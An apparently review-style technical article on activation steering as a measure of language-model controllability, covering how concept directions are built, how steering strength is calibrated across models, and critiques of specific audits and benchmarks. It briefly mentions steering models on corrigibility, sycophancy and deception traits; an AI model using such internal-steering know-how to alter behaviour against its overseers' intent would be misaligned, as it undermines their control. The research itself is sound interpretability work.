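# Measuring how controllable a language model is by steering along concept directions: concept sets, coefficient grids and controls

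## What it means to steer a model along a concept direction

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model generates text, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the numbers that the model computes internally. If the vector represents a concept, such as Paris, anger or flattery, the text tends to shift toward that concept. Researchers first used the technique to control models, and now also use it to measure how controllable they are. The more reliably steering shifts a model's output, the more controllable the model is considered to be. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

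### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It estimates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately.

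*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

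Since the layers communicate by addition, an experimenter can join in by adding something too. Steering at one layer is the operation

h' = h + c·v

where h is the residual stream at that layer and token position, v is the concept direction and c is the coefficient. A positive c pushes toward the concept, a negative c pushes away from it, and c = 0 leaves the model as it was. All later layers compute from h' instead of h. The experimenter usually repeats the addition at every token that the model generates, so the push persists for the whole answer.

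The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of neurons that write to it. Elhage and colleagues infer from this that many signals have to share the space. This is one reason to expect side effects from steering, since a vector that moves one concept may well overlap with the directions of others.

### Where the direction comes from

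The simplest recipe is difference-in-means, or DiffMean. The experimenter collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, averages the activations of each set at the chosen layer, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, compute such directions from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without.

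Suppose a toy model has a residual stream with only two dimensions. Three sentences about Paris produce the activations (4, 3), (5, 2) and (3, 4), and three neutral sentences, about tax forms, bicycles and rain, produce (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The Paris mean is (4, 3) and the neutral mean is (1, 2), so the difference between them is v = (3, 1). Partway through a bread recipe, the model's activation is (1, 1). Adding v with a coefficient of c = 1 moves it to (4, 2), close to the Paris activations, and the later layers compute roughly as they would for a text about Paris. With c = 3, the activation becomes (10, 4), which is far from every other activation in the example, and the later layers have not been trained on such inputs. In real models, the text gets worse at this stage. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) limited their coefficients in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation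 Addition* because both human readers and GPT-4 judged that larger ones degraded the writing.

Suppose that the second coordinate of v tracks the tone of a travel guide and has nothing to do with Paris, and that the Paris sentences happened to come from guidebooks. DiffMean picks up every average difference between the two sets, wanted or not, so this v pushes toward guidebook prose as well as toward Paris. Better-matched texts would remove the problem. If each Paris sentence were paired with a sentence about Rome in the same style, and the Rome sentences had activations (1, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 4), their mean would be (1, 3) and the subtraction would give (3, 0).

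Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, builds this matching into the data. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once in the letter that shows its opposite. For example, one question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; the letter for "yes" shows willingness to accept correction and the letter for "no" shows resistance. The experimenter records the activation at the answer letter, subtracts within each pair, and averages over the pairs. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so CAA is DiffMean with better-controlled texts. The two texts in a pair still differ in their answer letter, however. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the answer was "A" or "B", and this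 difference cancels only if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often.

A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, and the weight vector then serves as v. In the toy example, the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the Paris sentences and the neutral ones has weights (1, 1), because the two coordinates add up to 7 for every Paris sentence and to 3 for every neutral one. DiffMean gave (3, 1) from the same six sentences. The probe's training doesn't test how the model would behave if the weight vector were added to its activations. Wu and colleagues therefore score concept detection and steering as separate tasks.

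The last common source of directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labelled texts at the outset. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at a time. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back into the stream, and the second is the steering direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted such features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic, the model's developer, described one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek text, and in pictures. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at what activates it, so an SAE direction can fail to steer toward the named concept because the label is wrong. DiffMean avoids this risk by starting from the concept.

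### How steering acquired controls

Early steering methods found a vector by running a new optimization for each target. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which computes the vector by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Turner and colleagues also checked that the model still predicted unrelated text as well as before. Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al.) argued that a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours, so they averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. They tested seven behaviours on held-out questions and in free-form text, and used a general-knowledge exam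 to check whether steering damaged the model's other abilities.

The demand for a further kind of check predates both papers and comes from research on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe proves that a model represents grammar, or only that the probe is good at learning. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorizing. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and random accuracy selectivity, and it is 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same formula. The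 same concern applies to steering, because if a vector unrelated to the concept moves the score just as far, the score is weak evidence about the concept. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same control for steering. They shuffle which texts count as examples of the concept, then compute a control direction by DiffMean.

### Why researchers want a controllability score

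One purpose of steering is to compare models. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether steering three models from different developers makes their answers express the target better while staying fluent and following the instruction.

Steering can also be used to follow a model through its training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, took copies of one model, CrystalCoder, saved every 15,000 training steps, briefly trained each copy on dialogue, and steered it toward six emotions. The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. The model could write angrily on request well before that. If this result holds up, being able to express a concept and being steerable toward it are different abilities,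 and only a steering test can track the second. However, the study used a coefficient of 40 throughout, so the comparison assumes that 40 is an equally strong push at every checkpoint.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) compares steering scores for versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B from different stages of training. It reports that the score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 over the stages that produce the ordinary chat model, while the version trained for reasoning ended at 6.4, up from 4.2. The paper hypothesizes that safety training narrows what a model represents and reasoning training preserves it. The base model scored 0.0, which the paper notes may be because it does not follow instructions. If so, the zero reflects the test as much as the model, and the other differences are harder to interpret too.

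Researchers also use the score to rank steering methods. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier evaluations covered only a few methods on very small problems. Yang and colleagues used a broader set of measures and found no activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage.

In all of these uses, a low score may reflect the example texts used to build the vector rather than the model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that early optimism about steering faded as researchers saw its effect vary with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. It adds that the dataset used to build a vector often explains the vector's success better than the model does.

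### Four claims in one word

"The model is controllable" can mean at least four things, each needing its own comparison. Efficacy means that steering changes the target behaviour; the test compares the steered model with the same model at c = 0. Specificity means that the change is due to the labelled direction and would not follow from any disturbance of similar size; testing this requires steering along other directions, including random ones. Usability means that the text stays coherent and on topic and that the model keeps its other abilities. Transfer means that the effect holds on data not used to build the vector or choose the coefficient.

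Steering can be effective without being specific, usable or transferable, as an invented example shows. A researcher tries to make a model more cautious and tests it on 100 two-option questions. The model picks the cautious option 40 times without steering and 70 times with it, so steering is effective. But the cautious option is "A" in 85 of the questions, and a strongly disturbed model tends to answer "A". A random vector of the same length yields 68 cautious answers, so the effect is not specific to the concept direction. The steered model also repeats itself when writing freely, and its arithmetic accuracy drops from 80% to 35%, which makes it unusable. On new questions where the cautious option is "A" half the time, steering raises the count only from 48 to 50, so the effect barely transfers. A paper that reported only the rise from 40 to 70 would be accurate but would leave out all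 three failures.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested directions meant to stop two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from agreeing with users who are wrong. They wrote up each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who asserts something false and once with a user who is right. Steering improved both models' scores with the mistaken user under both scoring methods, which is the result a paper on such a direction would normally report. But it lowered scores with the correct user in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method. Luo and colleagues remark that this looks more like a general habit of contradicting the user than like factual correction.

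A steering effect can also carry over to new data while the quality of the answers drops further. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with DiffMean directions on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering raised expression of the concept by 0.31 in English and by an average of 0.31 in the other languages. But it lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and it lowered fluency by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

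## What a steering coefficient measures, and how to compare it across models

The effect of a coefficient c in h' = h + c·v depends on the length of the concept direction v and on the activation h, so the same c can have different effects in different models. Suppose the residual stream at the steered layer has a typical length of 10 in one model and 100 in another. If v has length 1, then c = 5 adds a vector half as long as the stream in the first model and one twentieth as long in the second. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so later layers respond mainly to the direction of h + c·v. If v is at right angles to h, c = 5 turns that direction by about 27 degrees in the first model and about 3 degrees in the second.

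Useful steering coefficients can differ between models by a factor of more than 50. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered seven open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, toward 20 behavioural styles. In one test, the model chooses whether to leave thirty jumbled spice jars as they are and rummage, or sort them alphabetically. For each model, the researchers looked for the negative and positive coefficients that moved such choices furthest apart while the answers stayed readable. With every direction scaled to length 1, these coefficients were −2 and +3 in Llama-3.1-8B, and −140 and +160 in Gemma-2-9B. Testing both models at +3 would probably have made Gemma look unsteerable.

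At least four units correct for this. Each keeps one aspect of the push equal and lets others vary.

### Fraction of the residual norm

The simplest correction expresses the push as a share of the stream's own length. Write ‖h‖ for the typical length, or norm, of the residual stream at the chosen layer, and u for the concept direction rescaled to length 1. Steering at a residual-norm fraction f is then

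h' = h + f·‖h‖·u

In terms of the original formula, f = c‖v‖/‖h‖. In the example above, c = 5 corresponds to f = 0.5 in the first model and f = 0.05 in the second.

Equal fractions move the residual stream equally far relative to its length, but the later layers may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. A push of f = 0.2 can therefore rewrite the answer along one direction and have almost no effect along another. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) use this unit to compare 17 models but caution that it does not guarantee an equal functional dose.

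### Distance between the two poles of a concept

Liu and colleagues use the concept itself as the measuring rod. Each of their styles has two poles, such as improvising and organizing, and they build a difference-in-means vector from the two. They call its length δ and report the relative coefficient

ĉ = c/δ

for a direction of length 1. A value of ĉ = 2 means that steering moves the stream twice as far as a real change from one pole to the other would. At the layers they used, δ ranged from 1.3 in Llama-3.1-8B to 50.2 in Gemma-2-9B. The raw coefficients differ by a factor of about 50 across the seven models, but the relative ones lie between −1.40 and −2.79 on the negative side and between +2.11 and +4.11 on the positive side.

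Liu and colleagues attribute this narrow band to the models rather than to their own procedure, because they chose each model's coefficients separately. This is reasonable for six of the seven models, whose chosen values lie inside the range tried. For Qwen2.5-32B, however, the chosen values of −100 and +150 are the outermost in the grid, so the best coefficients may lie further out, and the model's entry in the band is a lower bound.

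Natural shifts are useful because they refer to something the model does anyway, but they depend on the example texts. Sentences that mention Paris in passing will lie closer to neutral text than sentences entirely about Paris, so they give a smaller δ and a larger ĉ for the same push. The same number of natural shifts can also be a different fraction of the residual norm in different models. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the typical residual length was 10.45, one natural shift is about 12% of that length; in another model it could be twice that percentage.

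If an experimenter leaves a difference-in-means vector at its original length, ‖v‖ is the distance between the two averages, so c is already in units of the natural shift. A coefficient that one paper calls "raw" or uncalibrated may therefore be nearly the same quantity as another paper's calibrated coefficient.

### Shift in the output logits

A third unit measures the push at the far end of the model. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score, or logit, by multiplying the final activation by a vector W_y that belongs to token y. Adding γ·u to that activation changes the logit of token y by γ·uᵀW_y, where uᵀW_y multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, find the token that a direction promotes most and choose the strength accordingly:

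γ = τ/peak(u), where peak(u) is the largest value of uᵀW_y over the vocabulary

The target τ is the same for every concept. With τ = 5, a direction whose peak is 0.5 gets a strength of 10, and one whose peak is 2 gets a strength of 2.5. In both cases the most favoured token gains 5 logits by this direct route.

This keeps the largest direct push on any single token equal across concepts. It doesn't control how many other tokens rise too, or how the layers between the injection and the output change the vector. Madsen and colleagues apply the rule to Steerling-8B, which they trained to route its predictions through labelled concept vectors, so a large part of a concept's effect there comes through the direct route. They also add the vector at every layer from a chosen depth onward, and the pushes accumulate, so τ is a calibration target, not a forecast of the final logit. Their calibration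 makes concepts comparable within one model. τ could also be used across models, because logits mean the same thing in every model, but the direct route may be a poor guide to the total effect in an ordinary model steered at a middle layer.

### Disturbance of unrelated text

The fourth unit asks how much steering disturbs predictions that have nothing to do with the concept. Let p(y) be the probability of next token y without steering and p_c(y) its probability with steering. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

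KL = Σ p(y)·[log p(y) − log p_c(y)]

with the sum over all tokens. It is zero if steering leaves the probabilities alone, and it grows as they move apart. Luo and colleagues average it over a set of neutral prompts and a horizon of 16 tokens, and call the result κ. For each direction they search for the coefficient that brings κ to between 0.09 and 0.11. The search uses only the neutral prompts, so it cannot favour a coefficient that happens to improve the behaviour score.

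For small pushes, κ has a simple relation to c. Let g_y be the gradient of log p(y), which is the list of rates at which log p(y) changes as each coordinate of h changes, and let H_y be the matrix of second derivatives, which records how those rates themselves change. Then

log p_c(y) ≈ log p(y) + c·vᵀg_y + ½c²·vᵀH_y v

Substituting this into the formula for KL gives

KL ≈ −c·vᵀ[Σ p(y)g_y] − ½c²·vᵀ[Σ p(y)H_y]v

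The first bracket is zero. Multiplying g_y by p(y) gives the gradient of p(y) itself, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Differentiating that identity once more shows that the second bracket equals −Σ p(y)g_y g_yᵀ. Without its minus sign, this matrix is the Fisher information F, and so

KL ≈ ½c²·vᵀFv

The quantity vᵀFv measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a move along v. Averaging F over the neutral prompts turns the left side into κ. If steering acts on many token positions, h is their activations concatenated into one vector, and the algebra is unchanged. The KL is proportional to c², so doubling c quadruples the KL.

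Now let s be the behaviour score, for example the logit of a truthful answer minus the logit of a false one, and let ∇s be its gradient with respect to h. To first order, steering changes the score by

Δs ≈ c·vᵀ∇s

which only doubles when c doubles. Solving the KL formula for c and substituting it here gives the effect at a fixed budget:

Δs ≈ √(2κ)·vᵀ∇s/√(vᵀFv)

The length of v cancels, since doubling v doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

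Matching length and matching KL can rank directions differently. Suppose two directions have length 1. The first has vᵀFv = 4 and vᵀ∇s = 2, and the second has 1 for both. At c = 0.2, the first changes the score by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, but the first also produces a KL of 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the second. Raising the second direction's coefficient to 0.4 brings its KL to 0.08 and its effect to 0.4, the same as the first. At a fixed κ, directions can still differ in how well they line up with the behaviour relative to how much they disturb everything else. Luo and colleagues want this to vary because they use the unit to compare a concept direction with control directions.

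The formulas hold only near c = 0. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens with even odds and steering adds c to the logit of one of them, the approximation gives KL = c²/8. Raising c from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the true KL from 0.0050 to 0.0199, almost exactly fourfold. Raising c from 4 to 8 raises it from 1.33 to 3.31, only about 2.5 times as much. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, the quadratic law held in all 12 fits, but the effect per unit of √κ was not constant. In another experiment, which used directions learned by fine-tuning, the size of the perturbation grew about fivefold while the shift in the score grew only about threefold. They conclude that matching KL fixes only the point at which effects are compared, so a result at κ = 0.1 does not predict the result at κ = 0.4.

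Comparing models at equal KL is also difficult because F depends on how confident the model already is. For the two-token model above, F is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure. The confident model therefore needs a push about five times as large to reach the same small KL. A chat model with sharply peaked predictions might receive much stronger steering than its base model at the same KL. The choice of neutral prompts and the number of tokens also affect κ, so both should be reported with any KL value.

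### One push, five conversions

What counts as an equal push in two models can depend on the unit used. Suppose two hypothetical models each represent the same concept with a direction of length 1. At the steering layer, the residual length is 10 in model A and 100 in model B, the pole distance is 1.25 in A and 25 in B, the logit peak is 0.5 in A and 0.03 in B, and vᵀFv is 0.02 in A and 0.00045 in B. An experimenter steers A with c = 3 and wants an equal push in B.

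| Quantity to match | Value in A at c = 3 | Coefficient needed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 3 | 3 |
| Residual-norm fraction | 0.30 | 30 |
| Natural shifts between poles | 2.4 | 60 |
| Peak logit shift | 1.5 | 50 |
| Off-target KL (approximate) | 0.09 | 20 |

All four corrections rule out c = 3, but they give replacements ranging from 20 to 60. The conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of unit if B looks less steerable than A at every coefficient in that range, but it does if the ranking flips within it.

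An experimenter can avoid much of the problem by finding the best coefficient for each model separately and comparing the models at those coefficients. The unit then affects the comparison only through the range and spacing of the coefficients tried.

### An audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (a different Wu led the work on AXBENCH) examined whether larger models are easier to steer. They tested 17 open-weight models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Some are base models, such as the Qwen3 series, and others were trained to follow instructions, such as the Llama and Gemma models. The most detailed analysis covers five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

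The concept set contains 24 concepts in five categories: cities, persons, objects, animals and abstractions. The concepts form matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, Eagle and Dolphin, or Freedom and Justice. Each difference-in-means direction comes from three to eight sentences about the concept and ten neutral ones. The score, measured on six neutral prompts like "My favourite … is", is the change in the log-probability of words for the target, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", minus the change for its partner's words.

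A concept passes if its own direction makes the target words more likely relative to the control words, its partner's direction does the reverse, and random directions do neither. Wu and colleagues judge each condition against results from shuffled labels or made-up concepts. The pass-rate is the share of concepts that meet all three conditions. It depends heavily on which coefficients they try, so they treat the average change in log-probability as the main measure.

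They began with a pipeline a researcher might use by default: a difference-in-means vector at its original length, one raw coefficient for all models, and the probability of the target's first token as the score. The effect rose steadily from the 0.6B to the 14B model, but this does not establish that steerability emerges with scale, because the size of the push differed between models. The raw vector's length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size.

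Expressing the push as a fraction of the residual norm was not enough to produce stable results. At a fixed point two thirds of the way through the layers, with f = 1, the pass-rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Wu and colleagues then tried three layers and five strengths, picked the best combination on three quarters of the concepts, scored it on the remaining quarter, and rotated the quarters. The pass-rates rose to 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75.

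The two series differ in concept set as well as operating point. Wu and colleagues started with eight concepts and expanded the set to 24 when they introduced held-out selection. The first five pass rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the fall from 0.88 to 0.25 is a drop from seven passing concepts to two. Some of the erratic pattern may therefore be small-sample noise. Wu and colleagues state that the two series are not comparable point for point.

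Held-out selection picked a layer about 80% of the way through every model, but this was the deepest of the three candidate layers, so the best layer could be deeper still. A more serious concern is that most strengths in the selection grid, which ran from 0.25 to 4, were above the strength at which one free-writing example broke down. In that example, with Llama-3.1-8B, the Paris direction at f = 0.2 moved a story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower, but at f = 0.35 the text collapsed into repetitions of "Parisian". The audit measures whether steering raises the probability of the right words, so a model can score well even when its prose is unusable.

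### Is the trend with size an artifact?

With coefficients expressed as fractions of the residual norm and the operating point selected on held-out data, the average effect was positive in all five Qwen3 models. It rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent emergence is a measurement artifact. They argue that correcting any one of the raw units, the score or the fixed operating point is enough to remove it.

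The interval does not rule out a trend. The models span about four and a half doublings, from 0.6B to 14B, so a slope at the upper limit of +0.73 per doubling would mean a gain of 3.3 across the series, compared with an average effect of about 12. Wu and colleagues call the test underpowered and estimate that excluding a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

Even that interval is probably too narrow for a claim about size. Wu and colleagues obtained it by resampling the concepts, which captures how much the slope depends on the choice of concepts but treats the five models as fixed. In order of model size, the average effects are +9.4, +17.2, +6.9, +13.2 and +13.1. An ordinary straight-line fit to these five numbers gives almost the same slope, +0.30, but its 95% interval is roughly −3.7 to +4.3 because the averages vary so much between models. The models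 come from separate training runs, so some of this variation may have nothing to do with size, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between the runs.

The factor decomposition, which is meant to isolate the cause of the apparent trend, is also less decisive than the conclusion suggests. Wu and colleagues kept the log-probability score and the 24 concepts constant and varied the units and the operating point. None of the four combinations showed a significant slope. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. With both the units and the operating point corrected, it was +0.31, with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05. The corrections made the estimate much less certain without shrinking it, so the lack of significance after correction is not evidence that they removed a trend.

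The first of these combinations differs from the default pipeline in its score, so the score is a plausible source of the steady rise. Probabilities can exaggerate differences between models that start from different baselines. For example, adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% in one model, but from 10% to 45% in a model where the word was already more likely. However, the decomposition never varies the score, so it does not show how much of the rise is due to the score.

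The units are a weaker explanation for the rise. If the size of the push varies irregularly between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual norm, the results should be irregular too, and it is not obvious why they would increase steadily. The default pipeline also leaves each difference-in-means vector at its original length, so its coefficient is a multiple of the natural shift from neutral text to the concept. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, that is a sensible unit for comparing models. The variation in residual-norm fraction shows that the two units disagree, but does not by itself show which one is right.

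Results for larger models do not establish whether steering effects shrink with model size. Steering still worked in all five models from 24B to 72B, with positive effects and intervals above zero: +22.9 for Gemma-2-27B, +7.1 for Qwen2.5-72B, +5.5 for Mistral-Small-24B, +4.9 for Qwen3-32B and +4.5 for Llama-3.1-70B. Four of these values fall at or below the bottom of the range for smaller models, and adding Qwen3-32B to the five smaller Qwen3 models would turn the fitted slope negative, to about −0.7. This might reflect a real decline or a more limited search. Wu and colleagues tried only two layers and three strengths for the large models and left out the weakest strength, f = 0.25, so a large model that responds best to weak steering would score too low. They also ran these models at reduced numerical precision, though a check on Qwen3-32B gave similar effects at two precisions, +4.9 and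 +4.3.

Differences between model families are larger than any trend with size. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored +29.4, while the similarly sized Qwen3-4B scored +6.9. Earlier work shows no consistent trend either. Wu and colleagues cite a study of Llama 2 models in which contrastive steering became less effective as the models grew. The audit gives good reason to distrust a scaling curve drawn from one raw coefficient and one layer, but it does not establish whether steerability rises, falls or stays level with size.

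### Comparing checkpoints during pretraining

The same problem affects comparisons between stages of one model's training, such as the CrystalCoder study by She and colleagues, in which an anger vector began to work only late in pretraining. They report that the most effective coefficient was about 10 for the Crystal series and about 3 for Amber, another 7B model with public checkpoints. They did not investigate why, but mention the scale of the models' internal activations as one possibility. The two series can't be compared at a shared coefficient, because a value of 10 would be more than three times the most effective value for Amber.

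Using a fixed coefficient also casts doubt on comparisons between checkpoints. She and colleagues say they applied a coefficient of 40 to the top ten layers, which seems inconsistent with the 10 they later give for Crystal. Whichever value applies, the length of the residual stream may well change during training. Suppose it grew from 50 to 200. A push of length 40 would fall from 80% of the stream's length to 20%. The early checkpoints would produce broken text and the later ones fluent, angry text, even if the model had represented anger equally well all along. The curve would look like the sudden emergence that She and colleagues report.

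Their results on reasoning questions have the same ambiguity. When they steered each checkpoint toward correct answers on four multiple-choice datasets, accuracy fell for early checkpoints and rose for later ones. She and colleagues attribute the early losses to noisy directions, but steering too strongly could also cause them.

Some of their evidence does not depend on the coefficient. They measured the angle between concept vectors from neighbouring checkpoints, which is unaffected by the vectors' length, and found that the vectors changed direction sharply around the time when steering began to work. This supports the view that something about the representation changes at that point. They also report that the match between the concept vector and the model's activations increases, but they measure it with a dot product, which grows with the length of the activations as well as with their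 alignment.

Comparisons between emotions at the same checkpoint are more reliable than comparisons across checkpoints, since the residual stream and the coefficient are the same for all six emotions. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust. Differences in sensitivity between the directions could explain part of this, but a change in the overall scale of the activations could not. The scoring also favours checkpoints that write like the final one, because ChatGPT rated each text against a steered answer from the finished chat model, which counted as 10 out of 10. To show that steerability itself emerges late, the experiment would need to search for the best coefficient at every checkpoint, or at least set the coefficient to the same fraction of the residual norm at each one.

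## Choosing the concepts

The same steering method can look weak or strong depending on the list of concepts. On AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues measured an average score of 0.239 out of 2 (about 12%) for difference-in-means. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 3.00 out of 4 (75%) for the same method on Gemma-2-9B, using the broadest concepts in SteerEval, their benchmark for comparing steering methods. Both benchmarks use the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and both used Gemma 2 models. They also differ in their judges, prompts and example texts, so the list of concepts doesn't explain the whole gap. But when Xu and colleagues used their most narrowly specified concepts with the same model, judge and procedure, the score fell from 3.00 to 0.09.

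### Labels taken from a sparse autoencoder

Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the labels that language models had given to features of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the 144 training texts for each concept. For the detection task, Wu and colleagues added hard negatives, texts that use a word from the concept in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be about a bank that lends money. The steering task replaces these texts with general instructions unrelated to the concept, and a judge model rates how well the model's answers incorporate the concept. Prompting scored 0.894 on this task, difference-in-means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165.

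Because the concepts are sampled at random, these averages estimate how well a method steers toward a typical labelled feature. But a typical feature may be a poor target for a test of controllability. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rejected the AXBENCH list for their dataset because many of its labels, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", were too specific to suit a wide range of prompts. Advice on apologizing to a neighbour has no natural place for such terms, so expressing the concept would make the answer worse. A low score for this combination would reflect the mismatch between concept and prompt as much as the model.

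Inaccurate labels also hurt SAE features more than difference-in-means, because difference-in-means starts from the concept. If a feature labelled "baseball" responds equally to cricket, its direction pushes toward both sports, but the judge scores only baseball. AXBENCH therefore tests the features and their labels together, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can be shallow.

### What happens when the labels improve

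*Steering LLMs?*, a rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), replaced the labels with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their own questions. They took posts from 11 forums and looked for SAE features that predict the tags. A feature predicts that a post has a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored the predictions with a version of F1, which counts both missed posts and false alarms. For a tag on 1% of posts, their settings weight a false alarm about ten times as heavily as a miss, so a feature scores well only if it rarely responds to posts without the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low expected effect on the output, then kept the 50 best of the remaining feature-tag pairs.

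On Gemma-2-9B, the selected features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in AXBENCH. Randomly chosen features with their original labels scored about as poorly as they did in AXBENCH. The selected features still scored below prompting overall, but they nearly matched it in how well the answers expressed the concept.

These results suggest that labelling and selection could credibly explain much of the original SAE score, but the comparison with LoRA is weak because the LoRA figure comes from AXBENCH's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on theirs. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical feature label. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

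Selecting features also changes what is measured. Wu and colleagues start from a concept and ask whether a method can steer toward it. Jørgensen and Hansen start from about 131,000 features and search for those that match some tag, so a concept without a matching feature never enters their average. They also tuned two selection settings to raise the concept ratings, though they held out one layer and four forums from the tuning. Removing the filter for expected effect on the output lowered the results only modestly. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original labels, so part of the improvement comes from picking better features rather than labeling them better. Differences in tuning the steering strength are a less likely cause. Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AXBENCH as using one strength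 for all features.

Selection also helped SAE features in Xie's *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language* (2025), which steered along the single most relevant feature, with a strength that decays from token to token. This outperformed difference-in-means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. It is less clear which properties make a feature good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether features that are easier to interpret also steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen report that this study found some correlation, most clearly in SAEs with few features active at a time. In Jørgensen and Hansen's own tests, however, the number of active features made little difference.

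### Are formatting concepts harder to steer?

Fan and colleagues wrote a list of 150 concepts for their dataset, ASTEER, with 50 at each of three levels of abstraction. Low-level concepts concern surface form, such as emojis, capital letters or a JSON object. Mid-level concepts concern how an answer proceeds, such as by asking a clarifying question or giving a warning. High-level concepts are mostly personas and topics. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on the same 50 prompts, using difference-in-means and probe directions at many strengths, which produced 1.42 million answers. Low-level concepts had the lowest success rate in all six combinations of model and method. With difference-in-means, steering succeeded in 9–12% of cases at the low level, 21–30% at the middle level and 20–27% at the high level.

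The result seems to conflict with *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which surveys 50 behaviours in five categories: style and format cues, persona archetypes such as pirates, personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. Bas and Novak steered Llama-3.1-8B at one layer with coefficients from 1 to 20, and a judge model rated how strongly each trait appeared. Style and format cues, along with persona archetypes, reached the highest peak scores.

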